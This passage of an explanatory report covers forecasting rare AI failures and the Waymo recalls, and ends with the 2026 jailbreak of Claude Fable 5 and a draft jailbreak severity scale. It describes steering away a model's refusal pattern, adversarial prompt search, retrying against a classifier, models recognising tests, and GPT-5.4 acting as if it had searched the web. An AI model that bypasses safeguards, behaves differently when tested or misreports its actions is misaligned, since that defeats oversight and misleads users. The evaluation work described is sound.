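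To measure these probabilities with fewer answers, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model, collect its answers, and correct for the fact that it gives harmful ones too often. Each harmful answer counts as

(its probability under the original model) ÷ (its probability under the unsafe version),

and each harmless answer counts as zero. The average over all the answers estimates the original model's probability of harm.

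Suppose the original model gives a particular harmful answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the unsafe version gives it half the time. Of 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 250 will be harmful. Each counts as 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 ÷ 500 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's true probability. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful ones.

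The researchers create the unsafe version through activation steering, which changes the numbers inside a model while it processes text. They compare these numbers for harmful and harmless requests, find the pattern associated with refusing, and partly remove it. If they remove too much, the unsafe version writes answers the original would almost never give, and the estimate then depends on a few answers with very large weights. They therefore blend the two models and use a tenth of the requests to choose the settings that give the steadiest estimates.

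The results matched those from 10,000 ordinary answers but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up). The reduction was larger for sycophancy because it was rarer.

A sample of 10,000 ordinary answers can barely measure a probability of 1 in 10,000, since it will contain only one harmful answer on average. Angell and colleagues also excluded requests with no harmful answers from the comparison. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, and the experiment doesn't directly check whether figures that small are right.

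### The test on 7,725 reworded queries

Angell and colleagues then tested whether the estimates predict what happens with new queries. They had another language model, Grok-3, reword the requests. Grok-3 refused four of the 313 and wrote 25 versions of each of the others, 7,725 in total. The rewordings mostly kept the same meaning and contained no tricks, but they could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Llama was about 1 in 8 million, but for the most harmful rewording it was 28%.

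The researchers put a random 30% of the queries in a test set and treated the other 70% as future use. If F is the share of test queries whose probability of harm is at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds the threshold is

1 − Fⁿ.

If 1% of the test queries exceed a threshold, the chance that at least one of 50 new queries will exceed it is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%. Angell and colleagues report that these forecasts reliably predicted the results for the remaining queries at several thresholds.

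This test was easier than it sounds. If the researchers split the rewordings at random, as their description suggests, most of the "new" queries were rewordings of requests already in the test set. The future set was also only a little over twice the size of the test set. Because this forecast uses the observed queries without extrapolating the tail, it gives zero probability of exceeding any threshold that no test query exceeded.

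The method requires access to a model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models. It also uses another language model to classify answers as harmful. The experiments covered only single questions to models that don't reason at length before answering.

The two approaches could be combined. Angell and colleagues suggest using their estimates in the extreme-value forecasts, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar suggestion for its own estimates. That would make the ten highest scores more accurate, but the forecast would still depend on extending a line through them.

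### Forecasts compared with real conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI compare forecasts with what happened to real users, which neither Jones nor Angell did. Their method is simpler and involves no extrapolation. They take real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, remove the last reply, and have the new model write its own. An automated grader counts the bad replies. After release, the same grader checks the new model's real conversations.

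The researchers studied about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Their forecasts were off by an average factor of 1.75. For GPT-5.4, they predicted 36.5 cases of harassing content per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 63.4. They revised their method after that model's release but before they looked at its real results.

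For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better on average than simply assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, and this assumption was more accurate for 9 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. But the simulation was closer for 8 of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This is an advantage because developers need forecasts most when rates are about to change.

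The close match may make the measurements look more accurate than they are. If the grader misses half of the bad replies both before and after release, the forecast will match the measured rate, but both will be half the true rate.

The study also provides little evidence about very rare failures. The researchers looked for new kinds of misbehaviour that occurred in more than about 0.003% of GPT-5.4's replies, and found none. At a billion replies a day, misbehaviour just below that rate would occur almost 29,000 times a day. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations probably wouldn't appear in a simulation of 1 million.

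### Why the worst prompt is a different question

Researchers can search for a query that makes the model fail instead of sampling queries. A program repeatedly alters a prompt, keeping the changes that make a harmful answer more likely. A successful search proves that the failure is possible, but not that anyone will trigger it in ordinary use.

Suppose the search program finds a string of 20 unrelated words that produces a dangerous answer every time, but that nobody would type by accident. Suppose also that people ask the chatbot 10 million ordinary questions about medicines each day, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a dangerous answer. Those questions would lead to about 1,000 dangerous answers a day, but the program would probably discard the questions because each one so rarely produces a dangerous answer.

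Jones and colleagues point out that a search can also miss a failure by varying the wrong part of the input. A program that varies the wording of one message won't find a flaw that appears only after a long conversation. The search may also get stuck on a prompt that no small change improves, even though a completely different prompt would work better.

OpenAI tests models on difficult prompts, which are real prompts that previously led models to misbehave, but the results can predict ordinary use poorly. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the rate of unsafe answers about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on this test but fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 in real conversations. The test found no unsafe answers about extremism from either model, but the real rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000. Across three releases, 13 comparable rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Williams and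 colleagues found that the difficult prompts correctly predicted the direction of 7 of these changes, while the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12.

A search for extreme behaviour can still produce a probability estimate. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generated random prompts, kept those with the most extreme answers, generated more prompts near them, and repeated the process. If each round keeps the top tenth, four rounds reach a level of behaviour that only 1 in 10,000 (0.1⁴) of the original random prompts would produce. They used this method to estimate how often 12 models give extremely long or repetitive answers.

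That probability applies only to prompts generated in the chosen way, here by drawing sequences of word fragments from another model's vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues found that the results varied substantially with how prompts were generated, and they warn against treating these results as rates in real use.

A developer who wants to fix a rare behaviour also needs typical examples of it, not just the most extreme one. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares ways of producing such examples. None of the earlier training methods it tested beat the simple baseline of sampling from the model until it produces real examples, then training a copy of the model on them. This baseline is least practical for the rarest behaviours, because collecting the examples takes longest.

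### When future queries are different

All of these forecasts rely on the assumption that future queries will resemble the sampled ones. Jones and colleagues built this assumption into their method and didn't test what happens when it fails. Since an innocent rewording can change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, even a change in how people phrase the same questions could make the forecasts less accurate.

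A new group of users can cause such a change. If a chatbot gives most of its harmful answers in one dialect, its overall rate of harmful answers will rise in a region where more people write in that dialect, just as the invented taxi fleet's crash rate rose in a city with more roadwork.

For ordinary chat, the evidence is fairly reassuring. Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with much older models, and the average error rose only from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. But these conversations also came from ChatGPT models. The main study left out business customers, conversations with attached files and people who don't let OpenAI use their data, so its results may not apply to them.

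A model update changes the elicitation probabilities, so developers have to measure them again even if they reuse the same queries. Reusing old conversations worked fairly well within the GPT-5 series. The largest errors came mostly from differences between the simulation and the real product. For example, GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Without such differences, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. An update that adds a new ability is harder to forecast, because people will make requests that don't appear in old conversations.

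Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether its own transcripts came from tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real use. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones. The artificial queries that Jones and Angell used don't have this advantage.

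Developers can reduce some of these problems by continuing to forecast after release. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among real queries and updating the fitted line as new ones arrive. This would detect a gradual change in users, but it might be too slow for a sudden one.

These forecasts, like the rule of three, are least reliable against deliberate attackers. In the misuse experiments, the model that wrote the queries got no feedback on which ones had come close to working. A real attacker can send a promising query 10,000 times or keep rewording it. When Angell and colleagues took 100 answers to each of 100 harmful requests, Phi-4 answered 5% of the requests harmfully at least once. With the most harmful of the 25 rewordings, the figure was 31%. Searching for the worst prompt is the right test against such attackers because they do the same. A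 forecast from sampled attacks is still useful as a rough minimum, because attackers who learn from their failures should do at least as well as those who don't.

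## Telling a systematic flaw from an isolated failure

After a product fails in use, its developer has to decide whether to search for a stable cause or attribute the failure to chance. If the developer dismisses a systematic flaw, the flaw remains for the next person who triggers it. If it treats every isolated failure as systematic, it will spend months looking for causes that don't exist, and may withdraw a product that prevents more harm than it causes. Several tests can help, though none is conclusive on its own.

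### Reproducing the failure

The most direct test is to recreate the conditions and see whether the product fails again. If a lift gets stuck whenever someone presses 3 and 5 together, pressing them together a few more times will show that the failure has a stable cause.

The hard part is choosing which conditions to recreate. If engineers replay a car's sensor recordings through the same software, almost any failure will recur, even one that depended on a raindrop on a camera lens. They learn more by changing details that shouldn't matter, such as the position of the raindrop or the colour of the lorry ahead, and checking whether the car still fails.

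An unsuccessful attempt to reproduce a failure is weaker evidence. The tester may have left out the one condition that mattered, such as the weight of the people in the lift. A language model may also answer correctly by chance, even under the same conditions. If a flaw makes a chatbot recommend a wrong dose in one answer out of 50, a tester who asks the same question ten times has an 82% chance of seeing nothing wrong. It takes about 150 repeats to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

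### Identifying the cause

An identified cause is usually the strongest evidence of a systematic flaw, because it shows why the failure would recur and in which products. If an engineer finds that the lift's controller crashes when it receives two signals at once, she knows that every lift with the same controller has the flaw, even if only one has ever got stuck.

But it is easy to invent a plausible cause after a failure. If the cause is real, engineers should be able to use it to predict something new, such as which other lifts will get stuck, and removing it should stop the failure. Even a correct explanation can be incomplete, because two flaws may produce the same behaviour and engineers may stop looking after they find the first.

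Regulators can ask for the evidence they need to check an explanation. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo about its cars passing stopped school buses, NHTSA asked for the causes and video of each incident, the path the car had planned, and the movements it had predicted for everyone else on the road.

### Counting encounters with the trigger

A high failure rate when a particular trigger is present points to a stable cause, especially if the product rarely fails without that trigger. For example, if a lift gets stuck on nine of the ten trips when the power flickers, but on only one in 100,000 other trips, the link between the flickers and the failures is clear without a statistical test.

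A low failure rate is harder to interpret, because the trigger may be defined too broadly. Suppose a chatbot gives a wrong dose in one out of every 1,000 questions about children's medicines. Those errors could be random, or they could all come from questions that give the child's weight in pounds, if one question in 500 does so and the chatbot gets half of those wrong.

People report failures and not successes, so there is often no record of how many times the situation came up. NHTSA therefore asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus.

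### Other places and other versions

If a product fails in the same way in several cities, the cause is unlikely to be local, such as one badly placed sign. But a car that fails only in Minneapolis may still have a systematic flaw that snow triggers.

Comparing software versions can narrow down the possible causes of failures. If failures begin just after an update, the update may have caused them, but something else may have changed at the same time. For example, an update that reaches a fleet in September roughly coincides with the start of the school year. NHTSA asked Waymo for the exact software version in each incident and for every relevant design change since March 2020, which would help to separate the effects of updates from those of other changes.

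### Checking that the reports are independent

Several reports of the same incident are evidence of only one incident. NHTSA told Waymo to count each complaint, citation and lawsuit separately, even when they concerned the same event, but also asked for each event's time and GPS position, which would let it match reports of the same event.

The number of reports also depends on how closely people look for failures. Some school buses in Austin carry cameras that film any car that passes while the stop arm is out. A city with such cameras will report more violations than one without them, even if the cars behave identically in both. News coverage also increases reports, because people who have read about a failure are more likely to notice and report the next one.

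Separate incidents can also share their circumstances. If five cars drive into the same work zone on the same night, the same conditions have produced the same failure five times. That is good evidence of a stable cause, but it shows little about how often such conditions arise.

### Watching what happens after a fix

If engineers remove a suspected cause and the failures stop, they were probably right about the cause, provided the conditions that triggered the failures have recurred often enough since then. By the rule of three, 30 recurrences without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of about 10%.

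Failures that continue after a fix show that something is still wrong, but not what it is. The fix may have been inadequate, or engineers may have fixed one cause and left another. The length of the counting period also matters, because there can be more failures in the year after a fix than in the month before it even if the failure rate has fallen sharply.

### Severity

None of these tests measures harm. An isolated failure can do more harm than a systematic flaw, for example if the failure kills someone and the flaw only misspells a street name.

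In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, according to NHTSA. That is more physical harm than Waymo has reported from all its school-bus violations, but it is hard to tell from one collision whether the software has a flaw. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) reports Waymo's account that the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV and the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child. NHTSA is investigating whether the car should have driven more cautiously so close to a school at drop-off time. If its normal speed there was too high, the flaw would be systematic, even though the car did what its engineers intended.

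The severity of a suspected flaw should affect how much evidence a developer waits for before acting. A 10% chance that a product has a flaw that could kill a child is a good reason to restrict it at once. If the suspected flaw would only misspell street names, the fix can wait for the next update.

### A Bayesian example

When the cause is unknown, Bayes' rule can turn a count of incidents into a probability that there is a systematic flaw. The calculation needs the number of incidents expected if failures are isolated, the number expected if there is a systematic flaw, and a prior (the probability of a systematic flaw before considering the count).

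Suppose a company learns of four incidents in one month in which its chatbot recommended a wrong dose of the same medicine. It would expect 0.5 such incidents a month from isolated failures and 5 from a systematic flaw. If incidents are independent and happen at an average rate of λ per month, the probability of exactly k of them in a month is

e^(−λ) × λᵏ ÷ k!

For four incidents, this gives a probability of about 0.158% if failures are isolated and 17.5% if there is a flaw. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 111, meaning that four incidents are about 111 times as likely if there is a flaw.

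A prior of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio gives odds of 111 to 9, so the probability of a flaw is now

111 ÷ (111 + 9) ≈ 92.5%.

The result is very sensitive to the number of incidents, because each additional one multiplies the likelihood ratio by ten:

| Incidents in the month | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a flaw, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.011 | 0.1% |
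| 1 | 0.11 | 1.2% |
| 2 | 1.1 | 11% |
| 3 | 11 | 55% |
| 4 | 111 | 92.5% |
| 5 | 1,111 | 99.2% |

The result is also sensitive to the expected numbers, which are often guesses. If isolated failures produce one incident a month instead of 0.5, the likelihood ratio for four incidents falls to about 11 and the probability of a flaw to 56%. If isolated failures do produce 0.5 a month but a flaw would produce one instead of five, the probability is about 52%.

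The formula assumes that the incidents are independent. If all four reports came from members of one family who had shared the same conversation, the company should count one incident, and the probability would fall to 1.2%.

### Searching for clusters

A prior of 10% may be reasonable for a medicine that somebody already had reason to worry about, but it is much too high for one that a computer picked out by sorting every complaint.

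Suppose the company tracks 1,000 medicines, and isolated failures cause an average of 0.5 incidents a month for each. The chance that a particular medicine has four or more incidents in a given month by luck is only 0.18%. But with 1,000 medicines, there is an 83% chance that this happens to at least one. An analyst who looks for the largest cluster will usually find something alarming, even if the chatbot has no systematic flaws.

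If about one medicine in 1,000 has a real flaw, the prior for each is 0.1%. The likelihood ratio is still 111, but four incidents raise the probability only to about 10%. Counting cases gives the same answer. In an average month, 1.58 medicines without a flaw and 0.18 medicines with a flaw would have exactly four incidents, so about one in ten such clusters would come from a flawed medicine.

The problem gets worse if the analyst chooses the categories after seeing the complaints. Four wrong doses, each for a different medicine, may look unrelated until somebody notices that all four users were over 70 and wrote late at night. Almost any handful of incidents will have something in common if there are enough details to choose from.

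One remedy is to define the pattern, then test it on new data. If the same medicine has four incidents again the next month, the likelihood ratio applies a second time and the probability rises from 10% to 92.5%. But waiting a month leaves users exposed to the suspected flaw, so it is usually better to read the four conversations straight away and look for a cause.

### One incident can be enough

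A company that can identify a shared cause doesn't need to wait for a cluster of incidents. Waymo recalled 444 cars in February 2024 after two minor collisions with towed vehicles, and more than 670 after one car hit a utility pole that May, according to KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes* (2025). A recall doesn't necessarily take cars off the road, and federal law requires one even if the company has already fixed the safety defect, as NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* explains.

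Waymo's more recent recalls rest on very different amounts of evidence:

| Recall filed | Problem | Vehicles | Incidents | State of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | 12 citations | Update finished before the filing, but violations continued |
| May 2026 | Entering flooded lanes | 3,791 | 1 | Driving restrictions in place, final remedy not ready at filing |
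| June 2026 | Entering freeway work zones | 3,871 | At least 13 | Update finished in June, but cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn |
| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 11 | No freeway driving while Waymo works on a remedy |
| November 2026 | Disregarding an officer's signal | 4,488 | 1 collision | Update finished before the filing |

The flooded-lane recall followed one event. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, the car detected the water, slowed and drove on. Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports that the flood swept it away. Waymo restricted its fleet the same day and decided on a recall four days later.

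With the numbers from the Bayesian example, one incident would have lowered the probability of a flaw to about 1%. But the details of the incident were more informative than the count. If the car had failed to detect the water, the cause might have been a temporary sensor problem. Because it detected the water and still drove on, the likely cause was how its software responded to floods, and the other cars used the same driving system. Waymo estimated that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect.

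Waymo left the cause blank in its recall filing, which describes only what the cars may do. Knowing the behaviour was enough to justify a recall, but the first restrictions may not have prevented the behaviour. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

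The recall over officers directing traffic is also based on one known collision. In May 2026, a car failed to retain a police officer's hand signal once traffic hid him from view. It then hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026). As with the flood, the other cars shared the flaw, but Waymo took much longer to fix it this time. It began updating its cars in mid-September and finished on 6 November, six months after the collision.

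### School buses

NHTSA's school-bus investigation began with even less evidence than the flooded-lane recall. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) cites a single media report of a car in Atlanta that drove around a bus near children getting off. But Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and the agency concluded that similar incidents had probably happened before. When outsiders happen to notice one failure in a product used that much, others have likely gone unnoticed.

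Waymo's engineers found the cause by investigating why cars were passing stopped buses more often. According to the recall filing with NHTSA, the software already had a feature that moved a car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, it could classify a car waiting for a stopped school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would drive on. This mechanism makes the case that the release caused the rise much stronger. The timing alone would have been weak evidence, because the release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, early in the school year.

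The conditional failure rate is less clear. The 12 citations cover about seven weeks, roughly one for every 1.2 million miles. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January 2026 that the cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" (Education Week, 2026). If that means at least 2,000 a week, and the number was similar in the autumn, the cars received at most about one citation for every 1,200 encounters. But many violations never led to a citation. The encounters may also include buses that weren't picking anyone up, and the flaw was triggered only when the software also classified the car as being in the way.

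Waymo finished updating the affected cars on 17 November 2025, but the violations continued. The Austin school district reported five more that month, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of the cars involved may still have been running the old software, because the update took 12 days to reach the whole fleet, but that can't explain the violations in January.

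The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, describes one of these in detail in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus on 12 January, then sent a remote helper in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The helper answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped.

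This looks like a different failure from the one Waymo had fixed. The software stopped the car and a person made the mistake, so the incident isn't evidence that the update failed to correct the original flaw. The failure may still be systematic, because a procedure that lets one person's wrong answer send a car past a school bus is a stable property of the product, even though the slip itself is isolated. The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it released this account in March 2026.

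In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars to assess whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as saying that "a majority of incidents occurred after" Waymo completed the remedy. Bot Mutiny's blog post about the agency's filing, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), says the total number of incidents isn't public and stresses that a query is not a finding.

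"A majority" is hard to interpret without the total. The cars had run the faulty release for about two months before the update was complete, while NHTSA had many more months afterwards to collect reports. Suppose there were 12 incidents in the nine weeks before the fix and 20 in the 28 school weeks after it. Most incidents would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen from 1.3 to 0.7.

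Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). There were perhaps 20 school weeks between then and early November, in which the cars would have received about 34 citations at the previous autumn's rate. The absence of citations is strong evidence of improvement if police and schools kept looking for violations as hard as before. It is compatible with NHTSA's finding if most of the later violations happened during the winter. In that case, the first fix was probably incomplete, and a later change by Waymo may have worked better.

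### Closed freeway lanes

The evidence of recurrence is strongest for the freeway failures. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one Waymo car drove past ramp-closure signs into a work zone in Phoenix on 11 April 2026, and five cars did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes.

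These 13 entries fall on only three dates, so they may represent as few as three independent situations. But seven cars making the same mistake on the same day is close to a reproduction test, particularly if they all met the same closure.

Waymo said the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the work zone, or both. The Phoenix cars missed signs, while the Bay Area cars drove between cones, so the recall may well cover more than one flaw. Waymo told NHTSA in an amended filing that the new software recognises work zones better, gives them higher priority, and slows the car when it may be in one. Every driverless car had the update by 29 June.

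AutoSpies reports that Waymo's cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents from 1 October to 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Unlike some of the school-bus violations in November 2025, these incidents can't be blamed on cars still waiting for an update. The cause may not be exactly the same as in the spring, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo attributes the new recall to unusual circumstances. But the cars drove into closed lanes again after two rounds of corrections, so it is very hard to believe that the incidents were unrelated. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the new recall and the one over officers' signals each cover all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles.

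### California's freeway ban

On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It cited three cars that had entered a work zone near Burlingame on 5 November, and another that had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic in San Francisco the next day. The department called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering places "where construction workers, vehicles and equipment are present" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its other markets.

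Waymo emphasises that the work-zone incidents involved no collisions or injuries. It called them "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, and it points to its rate of injury crashes, which is much lower than that of human drivers. In Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, the company calls its November recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach". The Los Angeles Times analysed federal data for *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, which supports part of this account.

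Both sides can be right about safety because they describe different rates. Waymo's figures cover all its driving, and closed lanes are a tiny part of that. If its cars still drove about two million miles a week in the autumn of 2026, the 11 recent entries amount to about one per million miles. Eleven entries without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 24% per entry. At that rate, even if every collision hurt someone, the flaw would add about 0.2 injury crashes per million miles. By Waymo's own figures, its cars have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers.

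The average over all of Waymo's driving doesn't measure the risk to a worker in a closed lane, though. A collision rate of 24% would mean that about one entry in four ends in a crash, possibly at freeway speed and among people on foot. The true rate may be much lower, but 11 entries without a collision are too few to establish that, and the entries on 5 and 9 November may not have been independent. Passengers had reason to be frightened too. CBS News interviewed Elliot Slade for *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. He was riding with his fiancée in May when their car sped through a work zone with police in pursuit. He thought they were going to die, but they were unharmed.

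Waymo has less support for calling the incidents "isolated". They are rare, but the flaw is systematic by the tests above, because Waymo itself identified causes in the software in its June filing and estimated that all the recalled vehicles had the defect.

The DMV's response fits this diagnosis fairly well. It closed freeways to the driverless cars but let them keep driving on ordinary streets, where they presumably provide most of their safety benefit. Because of the ban, some people who would have taken a Waymo on the freeway will now travel with a human driver, who may be more likely to crash. A full comparison would also include how often human drivers enter closed work zones. But Waymo had already tried restrictions and a software update, and its cars were still entering closed lanes.

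When Waymo filed the new recall on 19 November, the ban was in force and the company was still working on a remedy. Before lifting the ban, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to work zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo can gather some of this evidence outside California, where it is still testing on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel, but more miles on open freeways will not help much. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one in 100 of the closures they meet, Waymo would need about 300 independent encounters with closures without entering any.

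## Judging how serious a safeguard bypass is

A jailbreak is harder to judge than a driverless car entering a closed lane, where a regulator can see what the car did and how close anyone came to getting hurt. Often the only evidence of a jailbreak is a demonstration by a researcher who meant no harm, so somebody has to work out what a criminal could do with the same technique. In June 2026, the US government and the AI company Anthropic reached very different conclusions about one such demonstration, and the public lost access to a leading language model for almost three weeks.

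### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding software vulnerabilities and writing code that exploits them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 went on general release with the strongest safeguards the company had used.

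Within days, the government learned that researchers at Amazon had got past those safeguards. Fable 5 had identified a number of software vulnerabilities for them and written code showing how to exploit one. Officials heard similar reports about researchers at several other companies, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

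On 12 June, at 5:21 pm Washington time, Anthropic received an export-control order that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison, who had a script checking whether Fable 5 still worked, records that his access ended at 9:59 that evening (Willison, 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*). CNAS describes the order as the first use of export-control powers to restrict an AI model.

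The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time.

A 99% block rate offers less protection if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the little that gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. It also looks for patterns of misuse afterwards, which might catch someone who tried 100 times. But the 99% figure applies only to the technique Amazon reported, and someone else may find another.

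### What each side claimed and who checked it

On the day of the order, Anthropic called the bypass "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". It said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. After testing other models, it reported that several less capable ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-source Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

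These tests are the best public evidence about the bypass, but they come from a company that badly wanted its model back on sale. Anthropic hasn't described how it ran them, which matters because a vulnerability is easier to find when somebody has already pointed out roughly where it is.

Much less is known about the government's case. CNAS quotes the administration as saying the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner", and the Commerce Department's order cited national security. Neither the department nor Amazon seems to have published its own account of the evidence. A credible source is a good reason to believe the bypass worked, but it is weak evidence of how much damage an attacker could have done with it. Amazon's researchers may have agreed with Anthropic that the results were modest. Anthropic says only that it worked with Amazon and the government to review them.

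Outsiders who have commented mostly side with Anthropic, though few of them have seen the report. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* calls the jailbreak "minor" at most, but says it knows very little about the details. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, mentions that the security expert Katie Moussouris discussed on a podcast her review of parts of the report. It appears to cite her in support of Anthropic's view that the model had done routine defensive work.

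The government's own testers may also have had a high opinion of the safeguards. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new versions and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Resilient Cyber says that CAISI also verified the 99% figure, but that isn't in Anthropic's post. If Anthropic is representing CAISI fairly, experts in the department that issued the order were impressed by the same safeguards that Amazon had got past. They could still have thought the order was right, since strong safeguards can have a dangerous gap.

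The tests on weaker models suggest that the results in Amazon's report would have given an attacker nothing new, but they leave open whether Amazon's technique would have worked on more dangerous requests than the ones in the report. Anthropic says the technique did not expose any of the abilities that set the underlying model apart.

Those abilities explain why officials were worried. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* concludes that Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the same line, was a big jump in AI's ability to exploit weaknesses in code. A jailbreak that made all of these abilities available to the public would be serious. Amazon's jailbreak probably didn't do that, but the government may not have been able to tell on 12 June.

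### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic blames part of the confusion on the lack of any agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. In early July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with its Glasswing partners. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability gain** | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools | It offers nothing new | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
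| **Breadth** | How many different targets and tasks it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many kinds of attack |
| **Ease of weaponization** | How much effort turns the jailbreak into a working attack | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| **Discoverability** | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public |

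Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill at using language models. A jailbreak might produce work that impresses a professional hacker but require a prompting specialist to use it. Unreliable output reduces the capability gain, because an attacker who has to pick one good exploit from among twenty bad ones needs the expertise that the model was supposed to provide.

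Assessors add the four scores and convert the total into a level, from CJS-0 ("informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below, so adding points multiplies the risk. If each extra point tripled the expected harm, two extra points would multiply it by nine, whichever axes they came from.

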